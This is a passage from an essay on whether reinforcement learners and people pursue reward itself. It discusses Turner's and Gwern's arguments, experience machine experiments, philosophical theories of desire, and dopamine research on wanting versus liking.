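The theorems are also only about behaviour. If their conditions held, the learner would end up choosing the drug over anything that gave less reward, but the proof wouldn't establish whether the learner represented reward or had just acquired very good habits.

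Turner says the theorems don't apply to real agents even in spirit, which may go too far. There could still be a tendency without the guarantee, and Christiano's argument requires only a tendency. People can also hear about the drug, which lets them compare options they have never tried.

### A network that follows the payoffs

Turner later limited his claim to model-free algorithms, which don't learn how the world works. The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks the narrower claim is still wrong, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that does something very like modelling the world.

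His example uses a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers that pay out at different rates. A model-free algorithm trains a simple network with no input to choose a lever. The left one pays, so the network learns to choose left. If the experimenter stops the training and swaps the payoffs, the network goes on choosing left indefinitely. If the training resumes, it first has to undo the earlier learning, which may take a long time.

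The same algorithm can also train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Suppose the network receives its past rewards as input, and the payoffs of the two levers swap from time to time during training. The experimenter then fixes the network's connections and swaps the payoffs once more. The network chooses the wrong lever a few times, gets no reward, and abruptly switches to the other one without further training.

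Gwern argues that the recurrent network has learned the equivalent of a probability calculation. As an illustration, suppose one lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and there is a 2 per cent chance that they have just swapped. The odds of a swap are then 2 to 98, or about 0.02. The lever that had been better fails 80 per cent of the time after a swap and 20 per cent otherwise, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four.

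| Failures in a row | Odds of a swap | Probability of a swap | Chance that the old lever pays next | Chance that the other lever pays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2% | 79% | 21% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 8% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 25% | 65% | 35% |
| 3 | 1.31 | 57% | 46% | 54% |
| 4 | 5.22 | 84% | 30% | 70% |

After the third failure, the odds favour the other lever. An ideal chooser would switch then, and a well-trained network should come close to this. Gwern says that if an extra input showed which lever was paying, the network would learn to use it and could switch without failing first. He compares this to telling a person that you have moved their cheese, so that they can go straight to the new place, whereas a mouse has to learn by trial and error.

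So a system trained by a model-free algorithm may still pursue reward. It is harder to say whether this network wants reward. Gwern calls reward its optimisation target, and its behaviour does track the payoffs closely. But he also says that the network could be replaced by a single line of code that keeps the current lever if recent rewards were high enough and otherwise switches, and hardly anyone would say that such a line of code wants anything.

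The network may be using its reward history as information, as a driver uses a fuel gauge. The gauge affects where she stops, but her goal is to have petrol in the tank, not to make the needle point to "full".

An experimenter could investigate this by adding a third lever that writes a win into the history without paying anything. If the training scores real payouts, a network that practises with this lever should learn to leave it alone. If the training scores whatever appears in the history, the network should learn to pull it every time. We can't infer which the original network would do from its skill with the other two levers, because it was never trained with the third. Turner's test for a reward optimiser doesn't help either, because it requires separating the reward from the task, and the task in a bandit is to get the reward.

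### Do people pursue reward badly?

Seth Herd, who studied dopamine and decision-making as a cognitive neuroscientist, thinks Turner's claim doesn't apply to people, because they plan. He believes people do pursue reward but are bad at it. When they face an important choice, they imagine a few outcomes that stand out and roughly average how rewarding they seem. This leaves out a great deal, so they often choose something that brings less reward than they could have had. Herd expects people to pursue future reward more strictly and accurately as they become more rational and capable.

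He acknowledges that people don't look like reward-seekers. Some give their lives for others, and most say they would refuse a machine that simulated a life of the most rewarding experiences. He argues that they refuse because they vividly imagine how much their families would suffer if they left, and this one terrible prediction outweighs many pleasant ones.

One reader doubted that capable people come to care more about reward. He thought some very rational people would choose what they hold most dear over reward when the two conflict. Even if intelligent people did care slightly more about reward, he argued, that wouldn't make it everyone's real goal, just as a slight preference for classical music among intelligent people wouldn't make it the true aim of musical taste. He added that a careful hedonist has to give up present pleasure for a distant future self, which already requires being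 able to care about something else.

Herd's view is also hard to test, because he can attribute any choice that brings less reward to a bad estimate, and he says he isn't sure how anyone would test it. But his account of why people refuse the machine does make a prediction. If they refuse because they imagine their families suffering, more of them should accept once that reason is gone.

### The experience machine

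The machine comes from *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974). Neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life. He told readers to assume that other people could plug in too, so nobody had to stay out to help others. In his 1989 version, you would not remember having plugged in.

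Most people say they would not enter Nozick's experience machine. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 first-year students preferred reality. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that, of 1,642 philosophers, 13 per cent said or leaned towards saying that they would enter the machine, and 77 per cent that they would not.

People might refuse because they care about real friends and real novels, or because they dislike giving up the life they have. Psychologists call an irrational preference for the way things are *status quo bias*. To separate these explanations, de Brigard reversed the question in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave it.

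According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, when de Brigard told people nothing about their real lives outside the machine, 54 per cent chose to leave it. When he said they were prisoners in a maximum security prison, only 13 per cent did. When he told others they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half still wanted to stay. The Monaco result is the most revealing, because a love of reality and a love of pleasure would both seem to favour leaving. In another version, he stressed that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59 per cent preferred to stay.

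There were only 24 students in each group, so 54 per cent could easily have been 40 or 65 with different students. The reversed question may also have reversed the bias, because life in the machine is now the familiar one. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that people who stay may be sensibly holding on to their relationships, which isn't a bias. De Brigard has kept to his view nevertheless. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he discusses risk aversion as another possible influence and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

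Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He described a stranger called Boris who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences happened in the machine. When Weijers asked which life Boris should choose for his own good, about 55 per cent of respondents chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's original question.

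Status quo bias explains only part of this difference. Weijers (2018) breaks it into three parts in his slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*. Removing distractions from Nozick's story accounts for 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger for 12, and dividing Boris's past equally between the machine and reality for 12. The distractions matter because many people don't accept the terms of the question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34 per cent of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study gave reasons of this kind, such as a worry that it might break down.

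Philosophers aren't much better at accepting the terms. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr found signs of such failures of imagination in 46 per cent of the philosophers who preferred reality and 39 per cent of the non-philosophers who did. So the large majority of philosophers who reject the machine is weaker evidence against Herd than it looks.

In Weijers's story, the machine also offers Boris a far more enjoyable life. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story to make both lives equally happy and showed it to 81 people online. Of these, 73 thought Boris should choose reality. If they had cared only about how pleasant his life would feel, they should have had no preference, and about half should have chosen each answer.

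The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Rowland made a serious mistake by not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A better objection is that even someone fairly sure that only pleasure matters might choose reality in case they are wrong, since Boris loses nothing by it. The result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

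Weijers's later experiment comes closest to testing Herd's explanation. He offered 140 people online a permanent place in a machine and told them to ignore the effects on their families. Even so, only 42 per cent thought they should accept. He made another 101 people the same offer but added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68 per cent of this group thought they should accept.

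Herd would predict this result, because nobody would be left behind to suffer. But we would expect the same result if people wanted to be with their friends for its own sake, since staying out would no longer let them do that. The woman in the pizzeria might refuse the machine while her friends were waiting for her, but accept it if the restaurant would always be empty. The experiment supports Herd's view that relationships keep people out of the machine, but it doesn't show that people value relationships for the reward they bring.

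### Wanting reward among other things

Much of this disagreement comes from treating the wish for reward as all or nothing. Rowland suggests that many people value pleasure most but still value other things for their own sake. For example, suppose someone gives a real life 5 points for pleasure and 2 for being real, for a total of 7. She will choose the machine if it offers 9 points of pleasure, but not if it offers only 5. She can therefore agree with the majority in both Weijers's experiment and Rowland's without changing what she values.

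An experiment by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven fits this picture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29 per cent of people favoured the machine in their version, but 53 per cent favoured a pill that would give them pleasant experiences. The pill would change how people feel but leave them in the real world with their friends. People seem much more willing to take extra pleasure when they have to give up less for it.

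Byrnes and Turner both allow for a mixture of this kind. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. In this case, they would behave like his reward optimisers. But his definition requires an agent to choose this way reliably, and far fewer people would give up their friends or children to have only the pleasure of their company.

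Someone who wanted only reward would treat the pizza, her friends and her children alike, as replaceable means to a signal. Someone who wanted reward only weakly might take the pleasant pill, try one more dessert and still refuse the electrode. Christiano's argument gives some reason to expect the wish for reward to grow as a learner comes to understand its situation, but it could remain one of many wishes, especially if the others lead the learner to avoid whatever would strengthen it.

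These experiments are about pleasant experiences, which may not be the same as the reward signal that trains a brain. Herd treats the two as closely connected, and thinks that by "fun" we mean frequent, strong bursts of dopamine. Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to reward prediction error, and doubts they are the same. If they are different, a person could want pleasure very much without wanting the reward signal that trained her brain.

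## What plays the part of reward in a human being?

When programmers train a learner, they decide what earns reward and write it into the program. Nobody does this for a person. The woman in the pizzeria gets tastes, voices and smiles with no reward values attached. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the reward paradox. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are observations like any others, so her brain has to work out for itself how good they are.

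A further difficulty is what de Font-Reaulx calls the *puzzle of reward*. In the standard theory, the number that teaches the learner is also what an ideal learner tries to collect. A person's teaching signal has to be simple enough for evolution to have built it in. But she may ultimately want the truth or her children's happiness, and it is hard to see how a newborn's brain could come with a signal for either.

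### Signals we are born with

Reward in a person may be just the signals that food, sex and bodily harm trigger from birth, with harm counting as negative. Everything else would then get its value by predicting these signals, as the tone does for the mouse and a $20 note does for us. This view, which de Font-Reaulx calls *nativism* and finds implicit in much neuroscience, fits reward's role in teaching well, because the signals are simple and their triggers stay the same.

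In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin explains why someone might also take these signals to show a person's goals. A person's innate reward function describes their most fundamental values, in the sense that they learned all their other values from it and would have learned different ones in different circumstances. Ice cream, books and particular friendships are not rewards on this account, because people have to learn to value them.

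The obvious objection is that this view makes love and science mere means. If the woman values her friends only because they predict innate signals, she doesn't value them for their own sake. Philosophers have long made the same objection to *psychological hedonism*, the view that all anyone ultimately wants is their own pleasure and the absence of pain. The two views differ if, as de Font-Reaulx argues in his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, pleasure is implausible as the reward signal. But both explain everything a person does by a single inner quantity.

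Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, gave the classic reply to hedonism in *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that we get pleasure from things because we already want them. Food pleases a hungry person, and the woman enjoys the evening because she is fond of the people she is with. If she had wanted only pleasure, she would have had no other desire for the evening to satisfy.

The philosopher Elliott Sober later pointed out a gap in this argument. Even if her wish for company must come before the pleasure, she might have that wish only because she wants pleasure and knows that company brings it. Some pleasures, such as an unexpected smell of baking, also seem to need no earlier desire. Butler's argument is weaker still against nativism, because sugar can set off an innate signal in a baby who has never wanted sugar. His distinction between what a desire is for and what we get when it is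 satisfied still holds.

A nativist can make a stronger case by adding to the list of innate rewards. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, reviews evidence that very young children seek closeness and help others in every culture studied, and that they are often curious when they have nothing else to gain. Butlin mentions the theory that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If these claims are right, the woman could value company and discovery from birth, though she would still have to learn to value these particular friends.

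A longer list doesn't help if the reward is the signal itself, because the best life would then be one spent wireheading. De Font-Reaulx notes that we see such behaviour, like compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem, and that we can resist it when we think about it.

### The reward theory of desire

Other philosophers think that reward explains what it is to want something. Timothy Schroeder proposed this in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) explains their theory as the view that to want something for its own sake is for your reward system to treat it as a reward. A thing counts as a reward if it triggers reinforcement learning.

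If this theory is true, what the woman wants for its own sake can't differ from what her brain optimises for. The theory also gives a reason for inferring what she wants from what a circuit does, which the argument from brain to person lacked. The reason comes from a method Schroeder calls *natural kindism*. We start with the role we associate with desire, getting people to act intentionally, and ask scientists which system in the brain plays that role. If it is much the same system in everyone, we conclude that desires are states of that system, as chemists concluded that water is H₂O.

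Her reward system treats being with her friends as a reward, but this doesn't mean she wants the reward signal. The signal makes their company a reward, much as votes make a candidate the winner without being the winner. So her goal can easily differ from the signal, though it can't differ from what her reward system favours.

The theory is about lasting desires, which people have even when asleep. Schroeder compares such a desire to a light bulb wired to a switch. Thinking of or seeing the desired thing flips the switch, and the light is the learning signal. The desire is the bulb, which is there even when unlit. This also fits the dopamine recordings, in which juice that a monkey fully expected caused no burst. The monkey still wanted juice, because its brain still counted the juice as reward and only the prediction error had disappeared.

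Philosophers often test theories of desire on a case that Warren Quinn described in 1993. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across, but he gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. He seems more like someone with a tic than someone who wants the radios on. Yet according to the most common theory, wanting something is being disposed to bring it about, so Radioman does want them on. The reward theory avoids this mistake because it doesn't treat a disposition to act as enough for desire.

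But Pober mentions a modified Radioman, whose reward system does produce the right signal when he turns on a radio, though nothing else about him changes. The reward theory implies that he wants the radios on, but many people would still hesitate to say so. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that pleasure and the other familiar effects of desire help us find it in the brain but don't define it. Similarly, we accept that a clear, drinkable liquid isn't water if its chemistry is different. It is less clear that we should be as ready to accept a brain scan showing that a man wants something he sees no point in, because he seems to have some authority about what he wants, of a kind that nobody has about water.

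Pober also describes Marge, who finds the thought of eating frog legs disgusting. She tries them to avoid upsetting her host and loves them. If a desire is a readiness to treat something as a reward when it arrives, Marge seems to have wanted frog legs even while the thought of eating them disgusted her. A defender of this view could say that she wanted tasty food for its own sake and didn't know frog legs were tasty. Arpaly and Schroeder treat many everyday wants this way. When an inexperienced dancer called Juan is pleased by his partner's smile, he probably wants the smile as an instance of approval.

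Pober prefers to change the theory. The reward system tracks both the reward it is receiving and the reward it expects, and he identifies desires with the expectations. On his version, Marge begins to want frog legs only once her reward system has learned to expect reward from them. The change matters for addiction, in which received and expected reward can differ greatly.

Both versions depend on the brain having a single reward system. Pober acknowledges that neuroscientists have questioned whether the circuit Schroeder picked out computes reward, though he thinks the brain does process and predict reward values somewhere. Butlin reports wide agreement that people learn values through several systems, which may not all have the same reward function. The same problem arises in treating emotion as a natural kind. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued that scientific explanations should drop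 the term "emotion" because it covers at least two kinds of process, just as "jade" covers two minerals. If "desire" also covers more than one kind of process, one of the woman's systems might treat her friends' company as a reward while another does not, and the theory would no longer give a single answer about what she wants.

### Goals that set the reward

Juechems and Summerfield reverse the usual order, so that a person has goals first and reward is the brain's measure of progress towards them. They start from the old idea that animals act to keep warmth, food and water near a desired level, or *setpoint*. They suggest that people learn further setpoints for things like financial security, professional status and moral worth. Reward is then how much closer an action brings someone to where they want to be:

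reward = distance from the setpoints before − distance afterwards

Suppose the woman is 4 units short of company and 3 units short of food. If we measure distance in a straight line, she is √(4² + 3²) = 5 units from her setpoints. A walk with a friend gives her one unit of company and reduces the distance to 4.24, so her reward is 0.76. A slice of pizza eaten alone gives her one unit of food and reduces the distance to 4.47, so her reward is 0.53. If she were shorter of food than of company, the pizza would give the larger reward.

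This explains why the same hamburger is worth less to someone who has just eaten, or to a committed vegetarian. It also explains why laboratory experiments rarely reveal the difference between this theory and the usual one. Every drop of juice reduces the distance for a thirsty monkey, so progress and reward look identical. They differ only once the monkey has had enough, and researchers have usually ended the session by then.

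In *Goal congruency dominates reward value*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated reward from fit with a person's goal by sometimes asking people to choose the worst option instead of the best. The most rewarding option fits the goal most closely when people are looking for the best option, and least closely when they are looking for the worst. In three behavioural studies and a brain-scanning study, fit with the goal influenced choices and brain activity more than reward did. Some brain signals that earlier researchers attributed to reward may therefore have reflected fit with the goal. Frömer and colleagues also found separate signals of expected reward, so the brain seems to keep track of both.

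### Can any image become a reward?

A stronger test is to give people a goal that could not already be rewarding and see whether their reward circuits respond when they reach it. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues tested this with volunteers in a brain scanner in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (2021). The volunteers learned by trial and error which choices were likely to succeed. In one condition, success earned points, which most people have learned to like. In the other, success displayed an abstract fractal image that the researchers had told them to treat as the goal.

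The goal image changed from trial to trial, and people saw each one only once (McDougle and colleagues, 2020, *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, preprint). An image therefore could not have gained value by repeatedly appearing alongside something good, as the mouse's tone did. If a reward circuit responded to an image, it did so because the person had just adopted that image as a goal.

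People learned from the images, which produced reliable reward-like signals in dopamine circuits, though these did not perfectly match the signals from points. Molinaro and Collins note in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems for goal achievement* that reward prediction errors after goal images were not statistically significant in the dorsomedial striatum, one of the areas that dopamine neurons send signals to. However, comparisons across the whole brain found no difference between images and points.

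The experiment also gave some evidence of how an image becomes a reward. *Executive function*, the set of abilities that let people keep a goal in mind and act on it, depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. When this area was more active as people took in the goal, their reward signals were more reliable once they reached it. McDougle and colleagues cautiously suggest that the prefrontal cortex sends deeper reward circuits information about what counts as success. Their caution is warranted because the scans showed only that the two kinds of activity went together.

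Molinaro and Collins investigated why people learned less well from images than from points. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, so guessing would be right a third of the time. When the goal image changed on every trial, 90 people chose correctly 79 per cent of the time for points and 65 per cent for images. When the goal image stayed the same throughout, another 93 people scored 79 per cent for points and 76 per cent for images. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from having to hold a new goal in mind. But some of the gap remained, and people said that getting a goal image felt less rewarding than getting a point.

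*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) reports six later experiments on how a goal becomes easier to learn from. In one, 54 people had to keep track of between one and four pairs of images in a block of trials, with one image in each pair as the goal. People learned less well when there were more pairs. In another, 51 people saw eight figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some cases a single feature marked out the goals, for example if every filled figure was a goal. People learned better in these cases than when they had to consider all three features together, even though they saw each figure equally often in both.

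Molinaro and Collins propose that people first hold a goal in working memory and later replace it with a simple rule they can apply automatically. The woman may have done something like this with her friends. She can tell at once that an evening is the sort she likes, without checking it against a list of what makes company good.

These are good reasons to believe that instructions can change what reward circuits respond to, even within a single trial. They are weaker evidence about what people want for its own sake. The volunteers presumably wanted to do well, and they may have valued the goal image only as a sign that they had. When the goal image stayed the same, people gradually came to like it more than the other image, but it is unlikely that any of them sought out fractals after the experiment.

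### Where do the goals come from?

If acquired goals determine what is rewarding, we still have to explain how people acquire those goals. Learning is the natural explanation, but de Font-Reaulx points out that learning needs a target, which the goal was supposed to provide. To learn the goal of proving a theorem from reward, a mathematician would already need another goal that made steps towards a proof rewarding, and we would then have to explain how they acquired that goal. He also doubts that proving Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, plays the same role in a mind as taking in calories, although the theory treats both as reward.

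Rigoli offers a way to stop the regress. Some goals are innate, and experience can turn a mere means to them into an end. Psychologists can test this by making the original reward worthless. Rigoli describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a signal came before sugar water. The researchers then gave the rats the sugar water with a chemical that made them ill. The rats still pressed a lever that produced the signal alone, which they should not have done if they had valued the signal only as a means to sugar water.

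Value can also spread to things further from the original reward. Rigoli describes another experiment, in which animals learned that a light came before food and then that a tone came before the light. After the researchers devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. He infers that the tone had become valuable independently of the food, though he notes that nobody has yet checked whether animals would press a lever to hear it. People can also adopt goals by imitating others. A child who sees her parents make a great effort to see their friends may come to want friends for their own sake.

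If Rigoli is right, nativists can accept that the woman first liked her friends because they came with food and comfort, and still allow that she now values them for themselves. Both views could then agree that innate rewards come first and acquired goals follow. However, the evidence concerns a signal in a cage, which is very different from a friendship.

Yet Rigoli's account leaves out that people seem to discover they were wrong about what was worth wanting. A man who spent his twenties pursuing status may decide that it was never worth much. On this account, experience gave him one goal and then another, and there was nothing he could have been wrong about when he had the first.

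### Reward as evidence

de Font-Reaulx thinks that the puzzle arises because the standard theory gives one number two jobs, and that in people the jobs belong to different things. On his view, *evidentialism*, the reward signal does the teaching, while the mind is after *basic value*, a hidden quantity about which the signal is evidence.

He compares this to seeing how far away something is. Light from a friend across the street produces a signal in the woman's retina, which her brain uses to represent the distance. The representation is about the distance, although the retinal signal changed it. Similarly, an evening with her friend produces a reward signal, which her brain uses to represent how valuable such evenings are. She has no more reason to want the reward signal than to want a signal in her retina.

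In mathematical terms, the standard learner maximises the expected total of r. The evidentialist learner maximises the expected total of a different quantity:

u = u_θ(s, a, s′)

Here u is the basic value of taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. It depends on θ, a fixed fact that the learner can't observe. (In the policy rule, θ stood for a learner's adjustable numbers, which are something else.) Instead of θ, the learner receives a signal o, whose probability depends on θ:

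P(o | s, a, s′, θ)

It uses these signals to work out how likely each possible value of θ is, then averages over those possibilities to estimate the value of its options. The standard theory is a special case in which the reward itself is the target.

Suppose the woman thinks an evening with some new friends is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, so her initial estimate of its worth is 0.5. Her reward signal will be strong on 80 per cent of such evenings if they are worth 1, and on 20 per cent if they are worth 0. After one evening with a strong signal, the probability that they are worth 1 rises to 0.8, and so does her estimate. After a second evening with a strong signal, both rise to 0.94.

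Now suppose she learns that someone put a pill in her drink on the second evening, and that the pill produces a strong signal whatever the company is like. The signal was then equally likely under either hypothesis, so her estimate goes back to 0.8. An ordinary reward learner would have come to value the pill, but for the evidentialist learner, taking it on purpose would only produce misleading evidence about what it wants. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured signal to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know how it works.

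People probably don't do these sums, and he shows that they needn't. The temporal-difference rule will still find the right values if it uses o in place of r, as long as the signal is correct on average for every step:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

This result assumes a simple learner that keeps a separate estimate for every situation. In such a learner, random errors in the signal cancel out over time, but consistent errors remain.

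Sugar is his example of a consistent error. Suppose basic value for someone is healthy eating, while their reward signal responds to sweetness. A doughnut might have a basic value of −1 but produce a signal of 2. If the learner starts by estimating the doughnut's value at 0, and each doughnut closes half the gap between its estimate and the signal, the estimate goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and settles near 2, so eating more doughnuts doesn't bring it any closer to −1.

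De Font-Reaulx describes wanting a doughnut, reading that it has 600 calories and wanting it less, without having taken a bite. Nativism has trouble explaining this if reading about calories sets off no innate signal, though a nativist could say that the label predicts harm. Juechems and Summerfield can explain it more easily. On their account, the person has one setpoint for food and another for health, and has just learned that the doughnut would take them further from the health setpoint.

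So we can't tell from the doughnut whether people are estimating one fixed value or balancing several acquired goals. An evidentialist would say that the man who gave up on status was always after the same thing and learned that status had little of it, whereas Juechems and Summerfield would say that he replaced one goal with another. It isn't obvious what observation would decide between the two theories, which is a weakness of both.

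### What is basic value?

A critic might question whether the sugar signal is misleading, since we could also describe the same person as wanting sweetness and getting excellent evidence about it. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does by his estimates of how holy things are, even if nothing is holy.

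This means he doesn't have to claim that value exists independently of us. But if nothing in the world is holy, it is hard to see how Kurt could receive misleading evidence about which things are holier than others. The comparison with distance is weakest here, because we can check our eyesight with a tape measure but have no similar way to check our sense of what is holy.

In his dissertation, de Font-Reaulx suggests a more ambitious answer. He argues that rational agents don't decide the value of an option any more than they decide its weight, and that evolution has plausibly tuned us to interpret reward signals in ways that steer us towards what is good for us. The signals could then be right or wrong about what is good for us. However, as with the taste for fat, what evolution gave us can stop being good for us when conditions change.

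If evidentialism is right, the woman may still want her friends for themselves, though the complaint about mere means might seem to return with basic value in place of reward. De Font-Reaulx does say that every motivational state aims at the same thing. But in the formula, u measures how much the evening itself is worth, so basic value isn't a separate product that her friends deliver. Wanting to be with them because it is worth a lot is arguably the same as valuing their company.

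### A dull visit

Suppose one of the woman's friends is ill and she visits him every Saturday. The visits are dull, and her reward signal is flat or negative each time. She says she goes for his sake.

A strict nativist must say that the visits are either a means to some later reward or a habit that will fade, and that she is mistaken if she thinks she ultimately wants anything other than reward. The reward theory of desire allows that she visits for his sake, even if she doesn't enjoy it, as long as her reward system would treat news of his recovery as a reward. If her reward system would treat nothing about him as a reward, then on this theory she doesn't want anything for his sake, even if she sincerely says she does.

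On the goal-based view, his recovery could be one of her setpoints, and the flat signal would show that she isn't getting closer to it. Her goal and her signal could also differ because she had lost track of the goal, which can happen when people have to hold a goal in mind. Evidentialism allows the widest gap between the two, since her reward signals could be wrong about the visits week after week and she could still value them because of everything else she knows about friendship and illness.

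### Values in the way a mind divides things up

These theories disagree about where value comes from, but they all suppose that the brain represents it as a quantity. Chandra Sripada, whom de Font-Reaulx cites, calls a version of this idea *valuationism*. According to Sripada, minds contain simple representations that track expected value and steer behaviour, and a mind can have them without having a concept of value. The woman's brain could therefore represent her friends' company as highly valuable without her thinking of it that way.

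Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, argues that representations of this kind are fundamental to having a mind. A mind represents things as better or worse, as well as how they are, and this helps determine even where people look and what they notice. She considers a stronger claim, that evaluation comes before perception and thought, but doesn't think there is enough evidence for it yet. She assumes that the mind assigns rewards subpersonally and deliberately leaves open how it does so.

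*Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) describes a case that suggests such quantities leave something out. Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she keeps meat and dairy apart, and we can suppose that her feelings and her brain's estimates of reward have changed to match. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?" She still separates the Sabbath from the rest of the week and counts days from sunset.

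Aronowitz thinks that Masha still values parts of her religious life, and that these values survive in her *state space*, the way she divides the world into situations and options. Every learner in this theory needs a state space before it can assign values to anything. In noughts and crosses, one player might consider only the positions on the board, while another also considers who has been winning or the look on her opponent's face. Their choices will differ even if both want to win equally.

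Two people who assign the same values to four possible evenings can choose differently if they start from different questions. Pizza with friends is worth 6 to each of them, pizza alone 4, curry with friends 9, and curry alone 0. One asks, "Pizza or curry?" If she judges each option by its average, pizza is worth 5 and curry 4.5, so she chooses pizza and may end up eating it alone. The other asks, "Friends or no friends?" Seeing friends is worth 7.5 on average and staying in is worth 2, so she calls her friends. Someone with unlimited time would compare all four evenings and choose curry with friends, whichever question she started from. Aronowitz accepts that her argument doesn't apply to ideal agents like this.

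A sceptic could say that Masha's question is a leftover habit rather than a value, and it would be odd to tell her that she still believes in keeping meat and dairy apart. Aronowitz answers that in an ideal mind the divisions might follow from the values and need no separate mention. Human divisions also come from other sources, such as the layout of buildings or which people are present, and they influence choices in systematic ways, so we can't fully explain what people do without them.

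*Goals and the Structure of Experience* takes this further in a formal theory, in which goals and the division into states shape each other, and maximising reward is only one possible goal for an agent. For Masha, this means that further learning from reward might not remove the old values. Even if cheese and beef became equally rewarding to her, she would still be choosing between meat and dairy.

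## When a craving conflicts with a considered goal, which is the person's own?

Suppose the woman in the pizzeria gave up smoking a year ago. As she leaves, she smells a cigarette and badly wants one. She doesn't expect to enjoy it much, and she thinks smoking it would be a mistake. She tells her friends that her brain wants a cigarette but she doesn't.

Someone who says a craving isn't really hers could mean exactly that, or she could be saying which of two desires she has decided to back. Either way, she has noticed that wanting something, liking it and judging it good don't always go together. Neuroscientists have studied the split between wanting and liking for decades, while philosophers have had more to say about judgement.

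### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they thought so too, until Berridge's experiments on rats changed their minds. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Researchers can drip a liquid into a rat's mouth and use these reactions as a sign of liking, even if the rat wouldn't have fetched the liquid itself. If dopamine produced pleasure, drugs that block it should have reduced the licking, but they didn't.

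In a more drastic experiment, the researchers used a toxin to remove 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine from the areas that dopamine neurons send signals to. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when sugar water reached their mouths, they licked their lips as usual, and they could still learn to dislike a sweet taste. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they did not show more signs of liking it.

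Berridge calls what dopamine contributes *incentive salience*, a pull that makes a reward, or a cue for it, attractive and hard to ignore. He writes "wanting" in quotation marks because the pull needn't involve a conscious desire. In one study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

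Lip-licking is a sign of pleasure, but it doesn't show how sugar feels to a rat. Studies of people point the same way, though. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward without reducing how much they say they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. These findings are evidence against the view that people pursue things only as far as they enjoy them, but they don't show that wanting and liking often conflict. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats such splits as exceptions that often result from artificial interference with dopamine.

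### The salt lever

The smell of food attracts a hungry person more than someone who has just eaten. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that a cue's attractiveness always depends on the animal's current bodily state as well as on what the animal has learned. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson (not Terry Robinson, who co-wrote the 2024 review) and Berridge tested an extreme version of this idea by asking whether a rat could suddenly want something it had only ever found disgusting.

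They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into their mouths. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, the rat got a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

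After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that mimic a severe shortage of salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it came out, and grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They showed no new interest in the lever that had been followed by nothing. Some days later, once their salt levels had returned to normal, they found the salt lever partly repulsive again.

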